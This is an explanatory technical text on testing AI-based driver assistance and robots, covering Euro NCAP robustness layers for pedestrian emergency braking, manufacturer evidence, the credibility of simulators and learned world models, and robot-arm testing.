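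Two of these variations change the pedestrian's movement. In one the dummy walks at 8 km/h, and in the other it starts 25% closer, at 3.0 m. Their effect can be estimated for a car that is 1.8 m wide, travels at *v* = 50 km/h and can brake at *a* = 8 m/s² without delay. To stop in time, the car must start braking at least *v*/(2*a*) = 0.87 s before it would hit the dummy at constant speed.

| Variation | First step to impact | First step to last chance to brake | Dummy's distance from the car's path at that moment |
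|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (5 km/h, 4.0 m) | 3.3 s | 2.4 s | 0.8 m |
| Faster (8 km/h, 4.0 m) | 2.3 s | 1.4 s | 1.5 m |
| Closer (5 km/h, 3.0 m) | 2.6 s | 1.7 s | 0.8 m |

The closer start mainly tests how quickly the car reacts. The faster dummy is harder, because the car must brake while the dummy is still 1.5 m outside its path. On a real street, many people who walk briskly towards the kerb stop there, so a car that brakes this early will also brake for some who never step out. A real car needs a few tenths of a second to build up brake pressure, so it must trigger the brakes even earlier.

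Other variations add objects without changing the dummy's movement. CA 002 lists nine for this scenario. One is a dark SUV parked 1.5 to 2.5 m beyond the pedestrian's path. A pedestrian in dark clothes stands out less against it, and its metal body returns a much stronger radar echo than a person does. Another is a rubbish bin or electrical cabinet that can hide the dummy's legs, placed 1.0 to 1.5 m before the path. The list also includes a second, stationary pedestrian, two parked bicycles, a row of four bollards and poles of three thicknesses.

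The thickest pole, a street lamp 23 cm across, stands 2.5 m to the side of the car's centreline. Seen from the middle of a car approaching at 50 km/h, it passes in front of the dummy about 1.6 s before impact, only 0.7 s before the last chance to brake. If the tracking software loses the dummy behind the pole and has to start again, it has very little time to estimate where the dummy is going.

The laboratory tests the two changes of movement whenever the draw selects them. Objects beside the road count as a perception layer, so the laboratory places the SUV, the bin or the pole on the track only if the Euro NCAP secretariat requests it. Any colour except red is enough for this layer too.

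### Keeping everything else the same

Raising the dummy's speed by 3 km/h is informative only if nothing else changes by a comparable amount. Euro NCAP therefore sets narrow limits for everything the layer does not alter.

| What the laboratory controls | Limits for the pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|
| Track | Dry, slope up to 1% along and 3% across, peak braking coefficient of at least 0.9 |
| Weather | 5 to 40 °C, no rain or snow, visibility above 1 km, wind below 10 m/s |
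| Daylight | Above 2,000 lux, no strong shadows, no driving towards or away from direct sun |
| Car | No more than 1.0 km/h above the set speed, within 5 cm of its path |
| Dummy | Within 0.2 km/h of the set speed and 5 cm of its path |
| Measurements | At least 100 a second, speed to 0.1 km/h, position to 3 cm |

No human driver could meet these limits consistently, so robots operate the steering wheel and the accelerator. The adult dummy has moving limbs and follows ISO 19206-2, the international standard for such targets. A motorised platform or a belt moves it across the road in time with the car, and satellite positioning synchronises their data. The laboratory uses the positions to find when the outline of the car's front end reaches an imaginary box around the dummy, and takes the car's speed at that moment as the impact speed. This assumes that the laboratory has calibrated its robots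 and instruments.

Technicians also prepare the car by running in its tyres and brakes, loading it with 200 kg including the driver and equipment, and setting any adjustable warning to its middle position. The manufacturer may ask for up to 100 km of ordinary driving so that the sensors can calibrate themselves, but it must not change anything that could influence the result.

Runs within these limits can still end differently. Suppose a car only just stops in time from 50 km/h. If the robot drives it at 51 km/h, which the rules allow, and the car starts braking at the same spot, it hits the dummy at √(51² − 50²) ≈ 10 km/h. Euro NCAP accepts a difference of only 2 km/h between the predicted and measured impact speeds, so this run would count as a failure. If no layer was in use, the manufacturer can then pay for two more runs, and the car passes if both succeed. A car that meets its prediction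 in half of all runs would pass 62.5% of the time under this procedure.

One robustness layer deliberately replaces robot control with a human driver. Drivers constantly make small corrections, and a car may interpret a movement of the wheel or the accelerator as the driver already responding to the danger. In the pedestrian crossing test, a test driver takes over the steering and the accelerator about 4 s before the expected impact, then looks at the car's screen or a phone to avoid reacting to the dummy. Because the exact impact location varies from run to run with a human driver, the laboratory compares the result with the prediction for the nearest case in the Standard Range.

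Driving robots also take the driver's place in tests where the car only gives a warning. In tests with a stationary car or motorcycle ahead, a robot presses the brake 1.2 s after the warning, to imitate a human driver's reaction time, and slows the car at about 4 m/s².

Laboratories that want to test emergency braking without taking part in the rating can use ISO's *Test method to evaluate the performance of autonomous emergency braking systems* (2023). Its second part covers the measuring equipment and test conditions for pedestrians. A laboratory's report should give the version of whichever document it follows, since Euro NCAP revised both the protocol and CA 002 in July 2026, during the first year of the new rating.

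### Four cars and many small changes

Before writing the rules, Euro NCAP's laboratories tested many variations on four cars. In the pedestrian tests, they changed the dummy's clothing, kept its legs still, made it jog on the spot, added a second pedestrian, and put speed bumps, cones and parked cars near its path. In other runs, the car weaved by about 0.2 or 0.4 m. For the test with a stationary car ahead, they turned the target by 45, 135 or 180 degrees.

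Most of the systems handled different speeds and impact locations until they had very little time to react, for instance when an obscured pedestrian was due to meet the car near its kerb-side edge. Palao and colleagues attribute these failures to late detection and late braking. Changes in the target's speed, direction or starting position generally reduced performance more than changes in appearance or surroundings. For some cars, though, a few traffic cones along the road or a parked car on the near side greatly reduced braking, even in simple scenarios where the same cars otherwise scored well.

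These results are good evidence that a high score at a fixed test point can hide a serious weakness, because a single car is enough to prove that. They are much weaker evidence about how common such weaknesses are, because the sample was only four cars and the published overview sorts the effects into broad bands, such as "more than half of the runs". Palao and colleagues also helped design the rating that the results support. They call the research exploratory and expect the official tests to give a better picture of the market, since Euro NCAP assessed more than 120 vehicles in 2025 alone.

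### Choosing the clutter from crash records

Euro NCAP needed a basis for choosing which objects, such as lamp posts, to use in its tests. For pedestrian tests, much of that basis came from VERDAS, a Swedish project that ran from May 2024 to August 2025 and proposed many of the variations in CA 002. Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, supported the project with about 3.4 million kronor, according to its *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance (VERDAS)*.

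The project began with German and Swedish crash records, which *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, by Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, describes in detail. In 52% to 69% of all collisions between cars and pedestrians, and 63% to 82% of the fatal ones, both were moving straight ahead on crossing paths. The researchers then studied individual crashes of this type, using photographs, police files, reconstructions and images from the cars' cameras. Of the 140 cases in their summary, 124 had roadside objects or other clutter, and 115 had at least one post on the side the pedestrian came from. In about half, something blocked the view just before the pedestrian stepped out, most often another vehicle. The posts fell into three groups with diameters of roughly 23, 12 and 7 cm, and CA 002 uses the same three sizes.

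The crash data also support the faster dummy. In the German reconstructions, pedestrians were moving at about 7 km/h on average when the car hit them, so the standard 5 km/h dummy is slower than a typical victim. At a crossing in Stockholm, most people moved at 4.5 to 6.5 km/h, and some who hurried across in front of a car reached up to 8 km/h. At a crossing in Norway, many pedestrians cut the corner instead of walking straight across, which is a reason to vary the dummy's direction as Euro NCAP does.

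Finding posts at 82% of crash sites does not show that they contributed to the crashes, because posts stand beside most urban crossings, including those where nobody has ever been hurt. To test whether they contributed, researchers would have to compare these sites with similar ones without crashes, or run the same car with and without the post. Petersson and colleagues did not choose the 140 cases at random and do not present them as representative. The cases do show that the empty surroundings of a standard track test are unusual on real streets, which is reason enough to add some objects.

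The follow-up project, *VERDAS 2*, ended in October 2026 and developed scenarios for cyclists. Vinnova's *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance 2 (VERDAS 2)* reports that some are already in the 2026 protocol and more are due in 2029. A third project will run until the end of 2027. China's rating programme plans a similar update in 2027, according to Petersson and colleagues. They point out that each programme has to start from its own market's crashes, roads and traffic rules, so the layers may differ between countries.

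### Evidence that the manufacturer supplies

The track conditions exclude rain, fog and low sun. Euro NCAP relies on the manufacturer's submissions for these and most other perception layers. In the nearside pedestrian scenario, the laboratory can select four of the ten layers for testing: driver input and the pedestrian's speed, starting position and direction. It cannot select the other six, which are a different type of pedestrian, different clothing, bad weather, low sun, headlamp glare and clutter. If a manufacturer claims every layer in every frontal scenario, about 4.3 of the 6 robustness points depend mainly on its own evidence.

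Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (Technical Bulletin CA 003, 2026) describes what this evidence should contain. The manufacturer explains how it tested the system, for example with a small fleet of instrumented cars or with data from customers' vehicles. It reports the distance driven, the shares driven at night and on wet roads, and the rates of correct detections and false alarms. For each layer and type of road user, it also submits at least three video clips of 3 to 5 seconds each in which the system classifies the road user correctly.

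Three clips of pedestrians in the rain show that the system can detect a pedestrian in the rain, but not how often it fails to, because the manufacturer chooses the clips. The detection rate would show this, but a manufacturer may leave fields blank and offer other evidence if the figures are unavailable or commercially sensitive. Euro NCAP checks whether the manufacturer has made a reasonable effort to test the system in these conditions. It does not compare the figures with a minimum or with those of other manufacturers, and it accepts some loss of performance as long as the function does not become completely unavailable.

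There are practical reasons for this arrangement, since a track team cannot schedule fog and a manufacturer with thousands of cars on the road has encountered far more rain than any laboratory. But the points for bad weather reward a company for documenting its tests, and consumers could easily mistake them for a measured result. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that the programme is not fully independent in this respect and call the arrangement transitional. Even without new track equipment, the programme would improve considerably if it required manufacturers to report the detection rate in rain and the number of pedestrians it is based on, and had a random sample of recordings checked independently.

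### Small rewards and published distances

Robustness accounts for a tenth of the points, so it has little influence on the result. The nearside pedestrian scenario offers 0.125 points for all ten of its layers, so a car that copes with a faster pedestrian, which is one layer, gains 0.0125 of the 60 points for frontal collisions. Palao and colleagues concede that a car can therefore earn a good overall rating and still react badly to small changes, but they expect robustness to account for a larger share in later versions. Manufacturers who plan several years ahead may respond more to that expected increase than to the points available today.

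Euro NCAP's low-speed collision tests have no robustness layers until 2029. These tests cover cars pulling away at junctions, drivers who press the wrong pedal, and car doors that open in front of cyclists. For now, Euro NCAP has only widened the range of speeds and positions in these tests, and this alone exposed weaknesses. In the door test, for example, a car parked close behind can block the radar that should detect the cyclist.

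Adding more variation would take more track time. The nearside pedestrian scenario has up to 60 cases, from six speeds, five impact locations and two kinds of light. Running each case once with each of the ten layers would take 600 runs, or 100 hours at ten minutes a run. The laboratory instead does six Standard Range runs with a layer, three by day and three at night. Three successes out of three are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. Manufacturers face the larger burden because they have to prepare for any test the laboratory might draw, and a supplier of test equipment told Just Auto that the volume of testing is one of their main challenges.

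The official tests never combine two layers, although a night run with a faster pedestrian does combine darkness with one. The tests would therefore miss a car that fails only when a pedestrian both moves fast and passes behind a pole. However, combining layers would make each run harder to set up and repeat.

Finally, the new tests are public, so manufacturers know the 77 cases of the braking test and can read in CA 002 that the pole stands 2.5 m from the centreline. Preparing for these tests requires a more capable system than preparing for the earlier four cases did, which gives manufacturers a better incentive. But a network trained on recordings of these exact layouts could again do better on the track than on the street. Euro NCAP could check for this by moving the pole to an unannounced position within a published range, for example between 2 and 4 m from the centreline. Manufacturers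 would still know what to prepare for, and the laboratory would need only a tape measure and a few extra runs.

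## Simulated tests and the evidence that a simulator can be trusted

Testing every robustness layer in Euro NCAP's nearside pedestrian scenario would take 600 runs and 100 hours on a track. A hundred computers could simulate those runs in about a minute, if each run lasts ten seconds and the computers work in real time. The simulations could also include head-on collisions, which would wreck a track team's equipment.

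The ISO/IEC draft *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2025) recommends simulation for physical systems with AI components because it is safe, gives developers quick feedback and covers cases that are hard to arrange in reality. Engineers can also vary the simulated surroundings, which helps expose a system that works only in one setting. But testers also need evidence that the real system would behave the same way as the simulated one.

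### From software to a moving car

A closed-loop simulation repeats a short cycle. The simulator places a car and a pedestrian on a virtual road and draws the image the car's camera would record. The driving software processes the image and sends a brake command. A vehicle model, a set of equations for the brakes, tyres and suspension, then calculates how the car moves over the next few hundredths of a second, and the simulator draws the next image from the new position.

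Simulated testing starts on ordinary computers. Engineers call it model-in-the-loop testing if they use an early model of the driving function, and software-in-the-loop testing if they use the code meant for the car. Such a test can miss delays on the car's own computer. If that computer takes 0.12 s to process an image and the developer's workstation takes 0.04 s, the real car travels 1.1 m further at 50 km/h before it brakes than the simulated one. Many simulations also skip the images and give the control software a list of objects with exact positions, which is much faster but doesn't test perception.

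Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the car's real computer to the simulator. Engineers feed artificial sensor data in through cables or place the sensors in front of screens. The University of York gives the example of an autonomous vehicle in a room with a bank of monitors. These tests can reveal slow processing, lost messages and rounding differences. However, the simulator has to run in real time, which limits the detail of its images, and ordinary monitors are not bright enough to imitate a low sun. The simulator usually still models the tyres and the road with equations.

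Vehicle-in-the-loop testing uses the whole car, on an empty track or a roller bench, with virtual road users. On a track, the braking is real, but the virtual pedestrian reflects no light or radar waves, so real glare and fog affect the road in the camera image but not the pedestrian. A 20 cm error in the car's measured position also misplaces the pedestrian by 20 cm.

Test reports should state which parts were real and which were simulated, because the abbreviations for test setups are ambiguous. In one ISO draft, "SiL" means software in the loop, while in an ISO/IEC draft, "SIL" means system in the loop.

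### Searching for failures

A parameter sweep runs a scenario at every combination of evenly spaced values. For the braking car, a team might vary the car's speed from 20 to 60 km/h in steps of 1 km/h, the pedestrian's speed from 1 to 3 m/s in steps of 0.1 m/s, and the rain from 0 to 10 mm/h in steps of 1 mm/h. This makes 41 × 21 × 11 = 9,471 runs, which 100 computers would finish in about 16 minutes. The sweep would catch a failure at 50 km/h, which the fifteen-run track plan misses. But a sweep of ten factors with 20 values each would take about 10 trillion runs.

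An optimiser needs far fewer runs because it uses each result to choose the next conditions. The team scores each run by how close the car came to failing, for example by the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian. Suppose the car stops 3 m short of a pedestrian who walks at 1.5 m/s, and 2.2 m short of one who walks at 1.7 m/s. The optimiser tries higher walking speeds, then moves the parked van, and continues until the gap reaches zero. Zenzic (2022), a British organisation for self-driving technology, describes a project that used optimisation this way, with Euro NCAP scenarios, to find edge cases.

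Using an optimiser to search for failures works best when performance gets worse gradually. If the gap between performance and the failure threshold stays the same right up to a sudden failure, as it can with a neural network, the optimiser has nothing to guide it towards the failure. Starting the search from many different points helps, as does adding the network's confidence to the score that the optimiser uses.

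Optimisers also find collisions that no car could avoid. Braking from 50 km/h takes 12 m on dry asphalt, so hitting a pedestrian who steps out 8 m ahead is not evidence of a fault. Testers can simulate a careful driver in the same situation and discard the case if that driver also crashes, although the result depends on the reaction time they assume.

### Recovering the real failure rate from hard cases

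The optimiser picks situations that are likely to end in a collision, so 40 collisions in 500 runs does not mean that the car would hit 8% of pedestrians on the road. Drawing situations at random, as often as they occur on the road, would give the true rate but would take far too long for rare events. The EU's rules for automated driving mention 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as one possible safety target (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*). Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 3,400 years of continuous driving.

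Importance sampling is a way to use hard cases and still estimate the real rate. The tester simulates them more often than they occur and then gives each one a smaller weight:

*p̂* = (1/*N*) · Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) · *f*(*xᵢ*)/*g*(*xᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of runs, and *xᵢ* stands for the conditions in run *i*. *I* is 1 if the car hits the pedestrian and 0 if it does not, *f* is the probability of those conditions on the road, and *g* is their probability in the simulation. If a situation is 400 times as common in the simulation as on the road, a collision in it counts as 1/400 of a collision.

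The table applies this to 10,000 simulated crossings in heavy rain, with invented figures.

| Crossing | Share on the road | Share in the simulation | Weight | Runs | Collisions | Weighted collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in clear view | 99% | 30% | 3.3 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Walking out from behind a car | 0.9% | 30% | 0.03 | 3,000 | 30 | 0.9 |
| Running out from behind a van | 0.1% | 40% | 0.0025 | 4,000 | 240 | 0.6 |
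| All | 100% | 100% | | 10,000 | 270 | 1.5 |

The car hits the pedestrian in 2.7% of the runs, but the estimated rate on the road is 0.015%. The 95% interval is about 0.012% to 0.018%, which is below the limit of one failure in 5,000 crossings (0.02%) from the earlier heavy-rain example. Random sampling would need more than 500,000 runs for the same precision.

However, that interval is misleading because it is calculated as if clear-view crossings never fail. Each of those runs has a weight of 3.3, so one collision among them would have raised the estimate to 0.048%. After 3,000 runs without a collision, the failure rate in clear view could still be as high as 0.1%, five times the limit for all crossings. The team needs about 60,000 collision-free clear-view runs to rule this out, which takes less than two hours on 100 computers. Testers who concentrate on hard cases can easily forget these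 extra runs.

The estimate also depends on the traffic data. If pedestrians run out from behind vans in 0.3% of crossings instead of 0.1%, the estimate rises to 0.027%, which exceeds the limit, even though the car has not changed. Even with perfect traffic data, the estimate is for the simulated car, whose failure rate may differ from the real car's.

### What manufacturers have to document

Regulators have good reasons to trust physical tests. According to NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, these tests reflect a deep understanding of how products are likely to fail, laboratories follow a standard procedure, and repeated runs show that a pass was not luck. Simulation needs a substitute for each of these. For example, repeating a simulation with the same inputs usually gives an identical result, so repetition adds evidence only if the tester varies the inputs within their uncertainty.

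Toolchain credibility is the evidence that a simulator is accurate enough for the conclusion drawn from it. The toolchain includes the models of the sensors, the vehicle and the traffic, the input data, and the software that evaluates the results. GlobalAutoRegs reports that an amendment of 10 June 2026 to the UN's Global Technical Regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, and that the countries voted to adopt the amended text two weeks later.

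For the braking car, the stated scope might be pedestrian crossings by day and night at 20 to 60 km/h, on dry or wet asphalt, in rain up to 5 mm/h. The stated limitations might be that the toolchain does not model standing water or drops on the camera cover. The manufacturer then cannot use its simulations to support a claim about performance in rain of 10 mm/h, even if the software has a setting for it.

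According to Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft regulation also requires manufacturers to describe their assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate numerical errors and explain any differences between simulated and real results. One numerical error comes from the length of the time steps. If a simple simulator keeps the speed constant during each step of 0.05 s, it overstates the 19.3 m braking distance on a wet road by about 0.35 m. Halving the step halves the error, so engineers can estimate the error by running the same case with shorter steps.

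The EU's regulation on automated driving is more specific about uncertainty. Manufacturers must estimate critical inputs by robust means, such as repeated measurements, and give a distribution or confidence interval for parameters they cannot determine exactly. If ten braking tests on the wet track give decelerations between 4.7 and 5.3 m/s², the braking distance lies between 18.2 and 20.5 m, and the simulations should cover that range instead of using 5 m/s² every time. Manufacturers must also quantify the uncertainty from modelling assumptions, for example by comparing two different tyre models. They should separate variation that they can only estimate, such as gusts of wind, from uncertainty that more measurements would reduce.

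A sensitivity analysis shows which uncertainties matter. Engineers change one input at a time and record the effect. If 0.1 s more delay in the brakes adds 1.4 m to the stopping distance and a different texture on the buildings adds nothing, they should measure the brakes next.

The same EU rules require the manufacturer to deliver a "simulation handbook" with the matching release of the simulator and its data, and to keep the handbook up to date for as long as it uses them. This matters because a small update can invalidate old evidence. If a new version of the graphics software draws brighter reflections on wet asphalt, the manufacturer has to repeat the comparison with real runs before combining new results with old ones.

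The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, called the UN provisions "extremely prescriptive" because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff. It also criticised them for giving no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. London, whose employer rFpro sells simulators, likewise notes that the draft sets no level of fidelity and asks for quality in proportion to the risk.

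The complaint about staff is the weaker of the two. Staff competence is relevant because, as London points out, a simulation's accuracy depends entirely on how people configure it. The lack of a benchmark is a real gap, but a single error limit for all simulators would not fill it, because a simulation can be much less accurate when the car stops 10 m short of the pedestrian than when it stops 50 cm short. A better rule would require each manufacturer to set and justify its own error limit before comparing the simulator with reality. An industry group at the standards organisation ASAM is working on common measures of simulation quality, which would make such limits easier to compare.

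### Matching simulated runs with track runs

Ciuffo and colleagues' voluntary guidance treats verification and validation of the toolchain as separate steps. Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that the results agree with reality. A simulator can pass verification but fail validation if it solves the wrong equations. London reports that rFpro has validated its simulated fog against theoretical data and its camera model against both theory and experiments. Agreement with theory is useful, but tests in weather chambers have shown that the effects of real droplets and wet sensor covers can differ considerably from what a simple formula predicts.

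To validate the simulator for the braking car, a team records real runs and measures every input the simulator needs, including the exact path of the dummy, the rain rate and the light. It then simulates each run with those values and compares the simulated results with the real ones. If the team needs real data to tune the simulator, for example its tyre model, it should use other runs, for the same reason that developers keep test images out of the training data.

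The invented results below show the distance at which the car first detects the dummy.

| Conditions | Track | Simulator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 41.0 m | 42.0 m | +1.0 m |
| Day, wet road | 37.5 m | 39.0 m | +1.5 m |
| Day, rain 5 mm/h | 33.0 m | 35.5 m | +2.5 m |
| Day, rain 10 mm/h | 28.0 m | 32.0 m | +4.0 m |
| Night, rain 10 mm/h | 24.5 m | 31.0 m | +6.5 m |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.99, and the simulator puts the five conditions in the right order. But in the last row, at 50 km/h on a wet road, the real car needs 26.2 m to stop and hits the dummy at about 15 km/h, while the simulated car stops in time. The average difference of 3.1 m does not show this failure either, so the team should report the largest error in the unsafe direction, especially near the pass limit.

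The team can then improve the simulator, exclude rain at night from the simulator's scope, or add a safety margin. With a margin of 6.5 m, the simulated car would have to detect the dummy from 32.7 m away, and it would fail. Five runs are too few to show whether that margin would cover other runs, so the team would need more matched runs at night before relying on it.

IAMTS's *A Comprehensive Approach for the Validation of Virtual Testing Toolchains* (2021) is a free four-step guide to this kind of comparison. A draft ISO standard, which had reached its final stage before publication by June 2026, covers the qualification of whole virtual test environments, from pure software to vehicles in the loop. It excludes the validation of individual models of sensors or vehicle dynamics, so a laboratory will need separate evidence for those. The UN's rules for driver assistance, also published on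 EUR-Lex, include an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

### Checking simulated evidence on the track and the road

Under the UN rules, an authority can order confirmatory tests to check claims in the safety case, rather than accept the manufacturer's matched runs as they stand. GlobalAutoRegs summarises guidance that the European Commission proposed on choosing these tests. Under this guidance, the assessor may start from the system description and the safety case's claims, and may test inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. The tests may also be virtual if they stay within the toolchain's scope.

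A virtual confirmatory test is a good way to find out whether the manufacturer left out a difficult scenario. It cannot reveal an error in the simulator if the assessor uses the same one, because the manufacturer and the assessor would get the same wrong result, such as that the car detects the dummy from 31 m away in the rain at night. Finding such an error requires a track or road test, or at least an independent simulator.

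If the simulator's verdict is wrong in 5% of scenarios, ten randomly chosen track tests have only a 40% chance of including at least one of those scenarios. Random selection is still worthwhile because the manufacturer cannot prepare for it, and Euro NCAP uses it to check predictions. But an assessor will probably find more errors by also testing scenarios that the simulated car passed narrowly, or whose conditions were close to the limits of the toolchain's scope.

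Another proposal for the guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, covers what happens when a confirmatory test appears to show that a car does not comply. The assessor sends the results to the manufacturer, which repeats the same tests. If its results are consistent with the assessor's, the manufacturer must develop a remedy and provide evidence that it works. If they differ, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next. This protects manufacturers from a badly run test, but the summary gives no rule for cases in which the two sides cannot agree. An intermittent failure could easily lead to such a dispute, because a car that fails one run in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single repeat.

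According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft required manufacturers to demonstrate the credibility of their track and road tests as well as their simulators. This is sensible because physical tests can also rely on imitations, such as a dummy on a belt in place of a pedestrian.

The *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) from UNECE, the UN body that hosts the vehicle forum, presents the legal text beside explanations and examples, including some for simulation. The forum could adopt the final version in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Further changes are likely because an October 2026 outlook listed by GlobalAutoRegs includes open questions about testing and how to generate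 evidence.

The longest check on a simulator starts after the vehicle is approved. Under the EU rules, manufacturers must report to the approval authority every year and demonstrate that safety on the road is consistent with what they assessed before launch. If a fleet braked late for pedestrians on rainy nights, that would contradict the results from the simulator in the example.

### Test environments generated by a neural network

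Most simulators build their scenes from shapes, materials and lighting equations. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that they can be poor at reproducing complex road layouts, traffic behaviour, weather and materials. Some developers instead rebuild scenes from recordings. The images look realistic, but the other road users in them cannot learn new behaviour, as *WorldOcc* (2026) points out. Simulators based on game engines, such as the widely used CARLA, have traffic that reacts to the car but images that look artificial.

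A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what the sensors will record next. Developers train it on many driving recordings. In a test, it receives the latest camera images and the driving software's planned movement, and it generates the images that the cameras would record after that movement. The driving software plans again from the new images, and the cycle repeats. In *HelloWorld* (2026), for example, a world model generates views from several cameras for Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving model.

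The car can therefore leave the path of the original recording, unlike in an open-loop replay. But the further it goes, the less the recording can correct any mistakes. *HelloWorld* describes this as a central problem, because the driving model bases its decisions on generated images while the world model continues from its own earlier output. If each new frame made a pedestrian 1% smaller, the figure would be 18% shorter after 20 frames, and software that judges distance by size would place the pedestrian 22% too far away. *HelloWorld* adapts the world model to its own generated images to limit such errors.

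World models can also leave out the physics of the car. *ZYT-World* (2026) takes as input the change in the car's position and direction at each step, so engineers have to convert brake and steering commands into that form first. If they assume that the car always follows its plan, the simulated car can brake at 8 m/s² on a road where real tyres manage 5. They need a vehicle model between the driving software and the world model to prevent this. Speed is also a constraint, because *ZYT-World* generates images for seven cameras at four frames a second on two graphics processors. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 m between frames, which is coarse for an emergency stop. A pure software test can pause until more frames are ready, but a test with real hardware has to run in real time.

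Two studies from November 2026 compared results from world models with real data. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) checked whether driving software plans the same movement from simulated images as from the originals. The planned positions after four seconds differed by a median of 0.15 m, and the decision to go or stop was the same for 99.0% of frames. This is close agreement, but the simulated car replans every 0.53 s, or about 113 times a minute. If 1% of those decisions also differed, that would be about one a minute. The comparison started from real frames, so it does not measure the errors that build up when a world model continues from its own images.

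*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares simulated and real-world tests of whole systems. Engineers at the Chinese carmaker tested six versions of their driving software in a world model and in real vehicles. Both kinds of test ranked the six versions in the same order for dangerous lane changes and for late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because a better score in the simulation went with fewer such events on the road.

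With only six versions, the 95% intervals for the strength of the correlations are wide, from about 0.24 to 0.99 for the first and from 0.09 to 0.98 for the second. The result is encouraging for a developer deciding which version to put in a car next. It does not establish how often any version brakes late in real traffic, because a simulator can rank systems correctly and still overestimate how well they all perform, as in the matched runs above.

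### Could the simulator share the car's blind spots?

A company may train its world model and its driving software on recordings from the same fleet. If those recordings contain almost no pedestrians wearing reflective strips, the driving software may fail to recognise such pedestrians, and the world model may be unable to generate them. When a tester requests one, the world model might instead generate a pedestrian in ordinary dark clothes, whom the driving software detects. The test would then record a pass even though the software was not tested on a pedestrian wearing reflective strips.

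Test results are too favourable even if the world model and the car get only some of the same cases wrong. Suppose the car misses 2% of unusually dressed pedestrians. If the world model turns a random half of these pedestrians into ordinary ones, the test shows a failure rate of about 1%. If that half includes everyone the car would have missed, the test shows no failures. The overlap could grow if the company also trains the driving software inside the world model, as Xiaomi's engineers do, because the software can then adapt to the model's mistakes.

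Conventional simulators also have blind spots, since they contain only what an engineer thought to include. A world model may reproduce spray from a lorry or a cyclist's odd movements without anyone having programmed them. The overlap between a world model's blind spots and those of the driving software is still a particular problem, because there is no reason to expect an engineer's omissions, such as reflective strips, to match what the network failed to learn.

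Developers can reduce the overlap by training the world model on recordings from other cities, cameras or companies. They can also run the same scenarios in a different kind of simulator, in line with the EU's suggestion to compare modelling approaches. A game engine, for example, will render reflective strips if someone adds them to the scene, though it may do so crudely. If the car passes a scenario in one simulator and fails it in the other, the team knows to test that scenario on the track.

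The most direct way to check a simulator is to see whether it reproduces failures that have already happened. Waymo, for example, could run the software version that drove between the cones in May 2026 through a simulated copy of that closure. If the old version stops correctly there, the simulator is missing whatever caused the failure, and a pass by the new version is little evidence that the problem is fixed. A team can also use a track test for this check, by recording a run in which the car fails to detect a dummy with reflective strips and then simulating that run.

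This check works only for failures that someone has already found, so a world model is currently more useful for finding faults than for showing that there are none. When the model produces a collision, a team can recreate the scene with a dummy and find out within a day whether the fault is in the car or in the simulator. If a million simulated crossings produce no collision, the team has no such scene to recreate and still has to choose real tests without knowing what the simulator left out.

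## Testing robots that act on learned control

A car's basic task is to follow a route without hitting anything, whereas a robot arm may have to put away a mug, open a drawer or slice an apple, and almost all such tasks require contact. Many developers now control these arms with vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are learned policies that respond to written instructions as well as camera images. As with cars driven by a single AI model, there may be no separate perception output to score, so a tester has to let the robot act and record whether it completes the task.

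Robots that handle objects face perturbations that a camera hardly shows. To lift a mug of mass *m* between two fingers, a robot must press each finger against it with a force of at least *mg*/(2*μ*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* is the coefficient of friction. For a 300 g mug, the minimum is about 2.9 N if the mug is dry (*μ* = 0.5) and 7.4 N if it is wet (*μ* = 0.2). A policy that learned to grip dry mugs may drop a wet one that looks almost the same.

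Contact also makes success harder to define, because a robot can put a mug on the shelf but knock over a glass on the way. *RoboPRO* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, therefore reports collisions as well as successes. It counts a collision with an object whenever anything other than the target moves more than 1 cm or turns more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees).

Slightly lower reliability at each step can greatly reduce a robot's chance of completing a long task. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, a study from the Toyota Research Institute, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) divided apple slicing into 14 milestones, from picking up the apple to putting the knife away. If a robot passes each milestone 95% of the time, it completes the whole task 49% of the time. If a perturbation lowers the rate for each milestone to 90%, the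 completion rate falls to 23%. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* that errors can also carry over from one step to the next, so testing single movements reveals little about how a robot will perform on a long task.

### What the robot standards test

Existing robot standards mostly test the machine, whatever software controls it.

| Document | Robots | What a laboratory can test |
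|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 (2025) | Industrial robots and their work cells | Safety functions, stopping distance, limits on speed and contact force |
| ISO 18646, parts 1 to 3 | Service robots | Speed and stopping, navigation and obstacle avoidance, grip strength and door opening |
| Standards from ASTM Committee F45 | Mobile robots in factories and warehouses | Navigation in a marked area, docking |
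| ISO 25785-1 (in preparation in 2025) | Robots that must balance actively, such as walking ones | Safety requirements |

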